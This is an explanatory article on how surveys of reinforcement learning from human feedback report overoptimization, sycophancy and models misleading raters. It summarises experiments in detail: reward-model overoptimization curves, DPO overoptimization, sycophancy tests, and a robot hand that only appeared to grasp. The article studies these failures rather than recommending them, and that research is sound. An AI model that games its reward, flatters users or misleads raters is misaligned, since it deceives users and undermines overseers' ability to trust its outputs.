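# How surveys of reinforcement learning from human feedback report overoptimization, sycophancy and the misleading of raters

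## What RLHF is and how its surveys can be judged

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when people can recognize a good output but can't write a rule for scoring one. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the AI system then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

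*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, using Atari games and simulated robots. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language models that summarized Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. By 2023 RLHF had become the central method for finetuning the leading language models, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*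 (Casper and colleagues, 2023).

Researchers have also documented three failures of the method: models overoptimize the learned score, tell users what they want to hear, and learn to win approval for wrong answers. Many readers learn of these failures only from surveys, so it matters how precisely the surveys report them, and whether they present the failures as faults that engineers can remove or as signs that the approach itself has limits.

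### The three steps

Suppose a developer is training a chatbot. A user tells it that a jacket costs 80 dollars after a 20 percent discount, so the full price must have been 96 dollars, and asks whether that is right. The full price was actually 100 dollars, because the discounted price is 80 percent of it.

Before RLHF begins, the developer usually finetunes a language model on replies written by people, which produces the reference model. In the first step of RLHF, this model writes several replies to a user's message, and a rater (a person whose judgments supply the training signal) says which is best. Suppose a user says that an item priced at 80 dollars after a 20 percent discount originally cost 96 dollars. One reply corrects the user and gives 100 dollars. Another congratulates the user, shows tidy working (20 percent of 80 is 16, and 80 plus 16 is 96) and confirms the wrong figure.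 A careful rater picks the correction, but a hurried one might not, and the data don't record the reason for the choice. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies at a time, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs of replies.

In the second step the developer fits a reward model, which reads a message and a reply and returns a single number. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, adopt. For two replies $A$ and $B$ to the same message it reads

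$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

Here $x$ is the user's message, $r$ is the score, and the left side is the probability that a rater prefers $A$. This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts who will win. To fit the model, the developer minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs. In this formula, $y_w$ is the reply the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a gap in scores into a probability.

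Reward models fit raters' choices only loosely. When Ouyang and colleagues tested theirs, the models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4 percent of the time, and those of other raters 69.6 percent of the time. But the raters agreed with one another on only 72.6 percent of comparisons, so much of the error probably comes from disagreement between people rather than a badly fitted model.

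In the third step the developer trains the policy, which is the chatbot itself seen as a rule for producing replies. It starts as a copy of the reference model, and training pushes it toward replies with high scores, under a restraint:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

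The first term is the average score that the reward model $r_\phi$ gives to the policy's replies. The second is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the output distribution of the policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from that of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the developer sets $\beta$ to control how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

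What the penalty can do about a wrong score follows from a formula that Rafailov and colleagues use for the best possible policy under this objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reward model scores the flattering reply about the jacket one point too high. This error multiplies the odds of that reply against the correct one by $\exp(1/\beta)$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A strong penalty limits how far a mistaken score can shift the policy, but it does not correct the score, and it limits real improvements in the same way.

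Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to remove the need for a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on the raters' preference pairs, while still restraining it from moving far from the reference model.

### Where the failures enter

Overoptimization means training so far that the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes, and the gold reward is a score that represents what the developer wanted. This failure occurs in the third step and arises from errors made in the second. If raters tended to like replies that show their working, the reward model may favor working for its own sake, and the policy may then write six lines of arithmetic for a question that needs none. Experiments have plotted how the two rewards diverge.

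Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It can enter as early as the first step, when a rater picks the reply that congratulates the user. The reward model then learns that preference accurately, and the policy produces replies that fit it.

The third failure is the misleading of raters, in which the model learns behavior that makes raters approve wrong outputs more often, whether or not the model intends it. This behavior can arise when raters cannot or do not check the answers they compare, and the policy learns it during the third step. In the jacket example, the tidy working leads the rater to accept the wrong figure, and it could do so even if the user had never proposed a figure.

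The remedy for a failure depends on where the failure enters the process. A reward model that predicted raters' judgments perfectly would remove the errors that overoptimization exploits in the example above, but it would still reproduce raters' preference for flattery and give high scores to wrong answers that raters believe. To fix those failures, the developer has to change the judgments or get them from another source.

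Developers can improve raters' judgments. Stiennon and colleagues knew of an earlier project in which raters had thought well of summaries that the researchers considered poor. They gave their own raters detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room for questions. These raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. That is encouraging for summaries of under 48 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), which anyone can compare with the original post, but it is weaker evidence that raters can judge long code or specialist advice. Judgments can also differ from the developers' goal because of the instructions raters receive. During the model's training, the InstructGPT researchers, Ouyang and colleagues, asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation, they asked them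 to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, which they describe as what they really cared about.

An author who describes such failures can present them as fixable within RLHF (the engineering framing) or as a reason to need something other than RLHF (the limit framing). The title of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the engineering framing. Reward hacking is the general name for scoring well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, and overoptimization is one form of it. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) come close to a pure limit framing. They argue that any reward squeezes many human aims into one number, so that very different behaviors can earn the same score, and they call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks."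 But they present this account as a hypothesis and devote a chapter to mitigation. Many texts mix the framings in this way, so one has to label particular passages or conclusions before labeling a whole survey. Casper and colleagues draw a related distinction between tractable and fundamental problems.

### What a survey is for

Many people read a survey instead of the primary literature. A newcomer reads one to learn what the field knows, an engineer to choose a method, and an official or auditor perhaps to learn what can go wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) is for researchers and practitioners. *RLHF Deciphered* (2025) is for researchers who want to understand the method's difficulties and build on existing work. Casper and colleagues also propose auditing and disclosure standards, so their survey must also be meant for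 readers outside the laboratories. Few of these readers will look up the experiment behind each sentence, so they tend not to learn details that a survey leaves out.

What a survey should cover depends on its purpose. Casper and colleagues wrote a critical survey of RLHF's problems. Kaufmann and colleagues wrote a methods survey, which explains how people give feedback and how developers collect it and train on it. It focuses mainly on control tasks such as robotics, not chatbots, so it would be odd to expect as much about flattery from it as from a work on language models. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) is an algorithm survey, which compares variants of one training procedure. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* is a textbook.

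Four questions can be put to all of them, for each of the three failures:

1. Does the survey cite the primary study that established the failure?
2. Does it state the study's design and the size of the effect?
3. Does it place the failure under methods or under limitations?
4. Does it draw a conclusion from the failure?

A survey might contain the sentence "Overoptimization can occur, so a KL penalty is used." This is accurate, but it has no citation, so a reader who doubts it has no source to check. It also gives no experiment or figure to show whether "can occur" describes a curiosity in a toy model or a fault in every deployed chatbot. The sentence would probably appear in a chapter on methods, to justify a term in a formula. Its only conclusion is about that term, and it doesn't specify whether the penalty prevents overoptimization, delays it or only reduces it. A fuller version would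 name the experiment, identify the gold reward that stood in for human judgment, give the point at which that reward began to fall, and report whether a penalty moved that point.

Ouyang and colleagues write that they add the penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model," which is enough for a methods paragraph in a primary paper. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, explains more. It describes how nonsensical outputs can still earn high rewards because the reward model assigns a value to any string of tokens, sensible or not, and it cites earlier work for the penalty. But it says only that this happens when someone applies reinforcement learning "excessively," without explaining how a student could tell how much is too much.

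The questions test how much a reader could learn about a failure from the survey alone, so a "no" is not always a fault. A short textbook chapter cannot give the design of every experiment, and a methods survey will naturally discuss a penalty under methods.

### Dates and choice of surveys

It would be unfair to blame authors for missing work that did not yet exist, so a survey answers only for what was public at its last revision. The relevant dates are these:

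- June 2017: Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences.
- September 2020: Stiennon and colleagues on summaries.
- March 2022: Ouyang and colleagues on InstructGPT.
- October 2022: Gao, Schulman and Hilton on overoptimization, in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning the following year.
- December 2022: Perez and colleagues on behaviors of language models, sycophancy among them.
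- May 2023: Rafailov and colleagues on DPO.
- July 2023: the critical survey by Casper and colleagues, with a journal version in December.
- October 2023: Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy and its causes.
- December 2023: the methods survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, with a journal version on 27 July 2025.
- September 2024: Wen and colleagues on models that learn to mislead raters.
- March 2025: *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.
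- September 2025: *RLHF Deciphered*, in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys*.

The study by Wen and colleagues came out nine months after the journal version of Casper and colleagues' survey, so Casper and colleagues could not have reported it. Kaufmann and colleagues could have reported it in the 2025 journal version of their survey, but not in the text that circulated in spring 2024, so anyone criticizing their survey has to say which version they mean. The same applies to Lambert's book, which he revises online.

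The surveys compared here are a small sample, picked by hand to include different kinds of work, so they cannot support percentages for the whole field. Kaufmann and colleagues list 20 earlier surveys and survey-like articles on RLHF and related topics, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Learning from Rewards for Large Language Models* (2025) is one of many later surveys outside the sample. The answers to the four questions reflect one interpretation, and another reader might well disagree about whether a passage "draws a conclusion." Claims that a survey omits something need the most care and require access to the whole text, because a study that seems missing may be in an appendix.

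## What experiments show about reward-model overoptimization

To tell whether a policy has overoptimized, researchers need to judge its outputs with something other than the reward model used to train it. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the most detailed measurements use another AI model as the judge.

### The test with human judges

Stiennon and colleagues tested overoptimization with human raters in 2020. They trained a range of summarization policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and had raters compare each policy's summaries with those the Reddit posters had written. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. One policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats (units based on natural logarithms) from the starting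 model, compared with only 18 and 14 nats for the researchers' two final policies.

Other checks in the same paper show the kind of error a policy could exploit. The researchers took human-written summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the padded version higher about two-thirds of the time, while a 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only about a quarter of the time.

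Stiennon and colleagues also tried a simpler way to optimize, called best-of-n sampling, which needs no further training of the policy. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimization. They went up to n = 2,048 and compared their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by the reward models. So overoptimization also happens with rewards that aren't learned from human feedback.

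The experiment with different KL penalties is good evidence that overoptimization can lower actual quality, because people judged the outputs. But it used a single, early reward model, so it can't show how the decline depends on the reward model's size or training data.

### A reward model in place of the raters

Answering that question with people would take a huge number of labels. The differences in quality are often small, each one takes many comparisons to measure, and a curve needs many points. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the raters with a model. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score as the gold reward. The experiment went as follows:

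1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as the better answer. The researchers produced 100,000 of these comparisons and held back 10 percent for testing.
2. They trained proxy reward models on the comparisons, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters.
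4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model, which had played no direct part in the optimization.

All of these models used the GPT-3 architecture. The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores so that one point equaled one standard deviation. They also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, but left them out because they did little better than chance.

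### The two curves

In both kinds of optimization the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold reward as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling they fitted

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bo}n} - \beta_{\text{bo}n}\, d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

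$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

A larger $\alpha$ means more gain from optimization, and a larger $\beta$ means that the gain runs out sooner. (This $\beta$ is a fitted number. It is not the $\beta$ that sets the strength of the KL penalty.)

The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling needs no measurement, because it follows from n:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

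As an illustration, take the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The best-of-n curve then gives these results:

| $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | n | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing the answer with the highest proxy reward out of 150 raises the gold reward by one standard deviation. With 22,000 answers to choose from, the gain is a quarter smaller. With 24 million, the chosen answer's gold reward is on average no higher than that of a single answer from the policy. The proxy reward rises steadily throughout, so a developer who looked only at that would not see the decline.

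For any coefficients, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A figure caption in the paper gives the maximum score as $\alpha/2\beta$, which seems to be a mistake. In the example, that expression equals 2, the value of $d$ at the peak, while the maximum score is 1.) The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice its peak distance, so the decline under reinforcement learning is more drawn out.

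Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted, not by deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. They checked that a curve fitted to small divergences extended to larger ones, but they had already seen the data for the larger ones when they chose the formula. The formula also has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails for very small amounts of training.

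Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach either the gains or the losses, so a KL figure for one method can't be applied to the other. Best-of-n sampling only picks among answers from the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning further changes the policy. The two methods look more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had seen much the same with human raters. At equal average reward, the two methods gave summaries of similar quality, but the reinforcement learning policy had moved further from the starting policy.

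### Size and data

Larger proxy reward models gave better results. Under best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, the researchers could use one value of $\alpha$ for every size, and only $\beta$ shrank as the proxy grew. A developer with a larger reward model can therefore optimize for longer and reach a higher gold reward before it starts to decline.

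Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, though Gao and colleagues didn't find a trend as clear in the coefficients. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold reward as a single pass, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave a much higher gold reward.

The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. This is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's errors faster. The researchers list testing only two sizes as a limitation.

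### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. In a separate experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the penalty and plotted gold reward against KL divergence. The runs all followed the same curve, so the penalty changed neither the peak gold reward nor the divergence at which it occurred. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the training early.

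The penalty raised the proxy reward at any given divergence, so a run with a penalty looked better by the measure a developer can see, but it was no better by the gold reward.

A KL penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak, but only if the developer has another way to locate the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be especially sensitive to the training settings. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent versions, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained.

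### Why the gold reward falls

Gao and colleagues relate their results to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law covers several mechanisms, and not all of them would make the true reward fall.

Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus random noise. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise that happens to raise the score. If the noise and the gold reward are normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy reward is also a gain in the gold reward. The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls, so this kind of noise can't explain the drop in gold reward seen in experiments.

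The researchers think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the policy might keep lengthening its answers after the extra length stopped helping. The researchers had seen policies produce very long answers in other InstructGPT experiments. This explanation is their interpretation of the curves, and they didn't test it separately.

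If this explanation is right, developers should be able to limit the damage by collecting fresh comparisons on the policy's new answers and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues applied their formula to $k$ rounds of this process, assuming that the coefficients stay the same and the distances from each round add up. For the same total distance $d$, the final gold reward is higher than with a single round by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Wang and colleagues describe later work that fits this pattern: repeated retraining slowed overoptimization, but each round brought a smaller benefit.

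### Methods without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit, but it still overoptimizes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference model. In place of the gold reward, they used the policy's win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

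For all three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC), the win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. Many runs did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Rafailov and colleagues found similar trends for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma2-2b, on a dataset of conversations.

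They also fitted the reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues to the win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The data therefore support the general rise and fall but don't favor either formula over the other.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a DPO policy, which has no reward model to query, exploits the answers that the training data leave out. DPO's loss depends on the policy's relative probabilities for the two answers in each pair, so it barely constrains the probability of any answer that appears in no pair. Suppose the data contain only answers A and B to some prompt, and that one rater preferred A and another preferred B. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is at its minimum whenever the policy does too. The policy could give each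 of them 50 percent, or it could give each half a percent and put the other 99 percent on an answer C that nobody has rated. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, they found that all three methods did shift substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

A developer may get little warning of overoptimization, because how accurately a DPO policy ranked the preference pairs had almost no relation to its win rate. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem, so the policies must have been exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

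Policy size clearly mattered in these experiments, which seems to conflict with what Gao and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that a DPO policy acts as its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are less prone to overoptimization. Neither group tested this explanation.

### Where the result stands in 2026

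Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this question with newer and larger models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and they used 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward it reached.

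This peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 percent. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, explaining 99.0 percent of the variation compared with 99.2 percent for the square root, so the evidence for the square root comes mostly from the larger proxies.

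Aouad and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. In a simplified model where the rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. While $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, more optimization can bring more reward. Beyond that point the comparisons contain no further information to exploit, and the developer needs more data. Their advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The formula accounts for gains that level off, but it doesn't by itself predict that the gold reward will fall.

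The trend held when the researchers made the labels inconsistent, as human labels are, so that about a third of them changed. But they only approximated reinforcement learning, by reweighting answers the starting policy had already generated, rather than training a policy with it. They propose testing human preferences and real policy training next.

The effect of policy size is unsettled. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) notes that the finding that overoptimization depends only weakly on policy size comes from just two sizes. It also cites conflicting earlier work in which more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones. Wang and colleagues report that stronger reasoning doesn't necessarily make generative reward models, which write out their judgments as text, more robust. Other remedies, such as combining several reward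 models into an ensemble, can reduce overoptimization.

### What a gold reward model cannot show

The gold reward in these experiments is a model's score, which can be wrong, so it is not a direct measure of quality. In one example, Gao and colleagues gave a policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters to select among n of its answers. At n = 10 the selected answer was a sponge, which is correct, and the gold model scored it 0.48. At n = 100 it was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a sentence about potholes as a structural weakness in a road, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. One riddle proves little, and the researchers note that single questions are much noisier than averages.

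The proxy and gold models also share an architecture, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels. Where both models have the same flaw, a policy that exploits it earns more gold reward, and the experiment counts this as an improvement. This would make overoptimization look milder than it is. But real raters differ from the gold model in so many ways that the true curve could be better or worse overall than the measured one. The human evidence from Stiennon and colleagues makes it unlikely that the fall itself is an artifact, but the particular coefficients can't reliably predict when human raters will start to prefer the older policy.

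The design treats whoever supplies the labels as correct by definition, which Gao and colleagues call their main limitation. Human raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted. The researchers mention a simulated robotic hand, from early work by Christiano and colleagues, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. When such behavior fools raters, a proxy can learn to reward it without its scores diverging from the gold scores, so this experiment cannot detect sycophancy or the misleading of raters.

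Gao and colleagues also say their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warn that their curves may not hold for systems that are.

### What a precise survey sentence would contain

A survey with only a little space for the result could put it like this:

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters and optimized policies against proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model's score rose and then fell under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. It peaked higher with larger proxies, and a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early.

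The phrase about the stand-in is the most important one for a survey to keep, because without it readers will assume that people saw the quality go down. A survey claiming that people did see this should cite Stiennon and colleagues. A survey that also covers DPO should report that overoptimization occurs there too, and that Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge in their study.

The two fitted formulas are the most useful way to report the size of the effect, along with the range of model sizes and the amount of data used to fit them. A single KL value for the peak would be misleading because the peak varies with the method and the reward model. A survey that cites Gao and colleagues as showing that a KL penalty solves overoptimization misreports the finding.

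## What is known about sycophancy and its causes

Experiments with a gold reward model can't detect sycophancy, so researchers usually test for it by keeping a question the same, changing what the user says about it, and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### Four behaviors with one name

The word "sycophancy" covers at least four behaviors: agreeing with a false claim, abandoning a right answer, flattering the user, and endorsing poor conduct. A model can do one often and another much less often, so researchers test them separately.

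In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI assistants agree with false claims. They asked factual questions with and without a weak hint, in which the user suggested an answer but said they were really not sure, and measured how much a wrong hint lowered accuracy. They also chose 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly and wrote 300 prompts that credited them to the wrong poet. They then counted the replies that repeated the mistake without naming the real poet.

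Their second test checks whether the assistant abandons its answer when challenged. The assistant answers a question, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the assistant gives a final answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher version called SycEval, which has four levels of pushback, the strongest including a made-up citation. SycEval distinguishes "regressive" changes (right to wrong) from "progressive" ones (wrong to right). The distinction matters because giving up a wrong answer under pressure does the user no harm.

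To test for flattery, Sharma and colleagues asked AI assistants to comment on a poem, an argument or a solution to a math problem, once neutrally and once with a remark such as "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem." GPT-4 then judged whether the comments made after the remark were more positive than the neutral ones. The score is the difference between the effects of the liking and disliking remarks, since the quality of the work doesn't depend on who likes it.

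There is no answer key for judging whether a model has endorsed poor conduct, so researchers compare models' judgments with people's. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. Before any corrective training, models told the poster they were not at fault in 75.0 percent of the cases where the top-rated reply had blamed them. To test models without relying on the forum's verdict, the researchers also used pairs of posts that tell the same conflict from each side. Models told both narrators they were not at fault in 62.9 percent of these pairs.

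Definitions of sycophancy vary. Sharma and colleagues call a model sycophantic when it seeks human approval in unwanted ways. This includes persuading raters with convincing wrong answers, which Wen and colleagues later studied separately. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model validates something that called for correction, qualification or resistance. Because a raw agreement score treats "yes, you're right" as a failure even when the user is right, the paper's AI grader labels the validity of the user's claim before it classifies the reply. The grader matched the majority of three human labelers on 275 of 299 examples.

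### The first measurements

Perez and colleagues (2022) wrote prompts in which a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks for the model's view on a question of politics, philosophy or language research. The model picks one of two options, and the score is the share of picks that match the user's view, so 50 percent is neutral. The largest models, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view in more than 90 percent of their answers on philosophy and language research. Models trained without RLHF scored about as high as models trained with a lot of it.

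These prompts are artificial, because few people give their biography before asking a question. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested five released assistants (two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) on tasks closer to ordinary use, mostly with free-form answers, and found sycophancy in all five. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions when users challenged its correct answers. A wrong hint lowered accuracy by as much as 27 percent, with the largest drop in Llama 2 and the smallest in GPT-4. Assistants also changed answers after expressing high confidence in them.

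The developers of all five assistants had used human feedback to train them, so it was a plausible cause of the sycophancy. But they had also pretrained the assistants on large amounts of text and finetuned them on example replies, so the tests alone can't show which stage was responsible.

### What raters and preference models preferred

To look for the cause, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive, or a better match for the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the rater's choice for 71.3 percent of new pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data did about as well, so the features captured most of what that model had learned.

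All else equal, a single feature changed the chance that raters preferred a reply by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favored truthful replies, so when a user is wrong, the two preferences conflict and a reward model has to trade one against the other.

The researchers next had people and preference models (their term for reward models) choose between a reply that corrected a user's misconception and a well-written one that confirmed it. Both tended to prefer the truthful reply, but not reliably.

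When the researchers optimized replies against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest this happened because agreement is only one of several qualities the model rewards. For comparison, they also gave the same preference model a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Best-of-n sampling produced less truthful replies with the ordinary version than with this prompted version, so the preference model could favor truthful replies more strongly than it did by default.

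### How optimization amplifies a preference

A small preference among raters can grow into a large change in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider a prompt that implies a false belief and divide the possible replies into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing replies before optimization. Under the formula for the best possible policy, the share afterwards is

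$$p_\beta = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(\beta r)$ over the agreeing replies, and $m_0$ is the same average over the correcting ones. Their $\beta$ measures optimization pressure, so it is the inverse of the $\beta$ that sets the strength of the KL penalty. Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Their first theorem puts this more generally: any behavior becomes more common if, among the starting policy's replies, it goes together with a high value of $\exp(\beta r)$.

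Suppose, for example, that 30 percent of the starting policy's replies agree with the user, and that every agreeing reply earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one. Optimization multiplies the odds of agreement, initially 0.3 to 0.7, by $\exp(0.5\beta)$. The policy then agrees about 54 percent of the time at $\beta = 2$ and about 76 percent at $\beta = 4$. If the correcting replies earn the extra 0.5 instead, the same values of $\beta$ lower agreement to about 14 percent and about 5 percent. The reward determines whether agreement rises or falls, and stronger optimization makes the change larger.

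The amount of sycophancy after training also depends on the starting policy. If only 1 percent of its replies agree with the user, the 0.5 advantage raises agreement to about 7 percent at $\beta = 4$. A model that gives the correct answer high probability, whatever the user believes, has little sycophancy to amplify.

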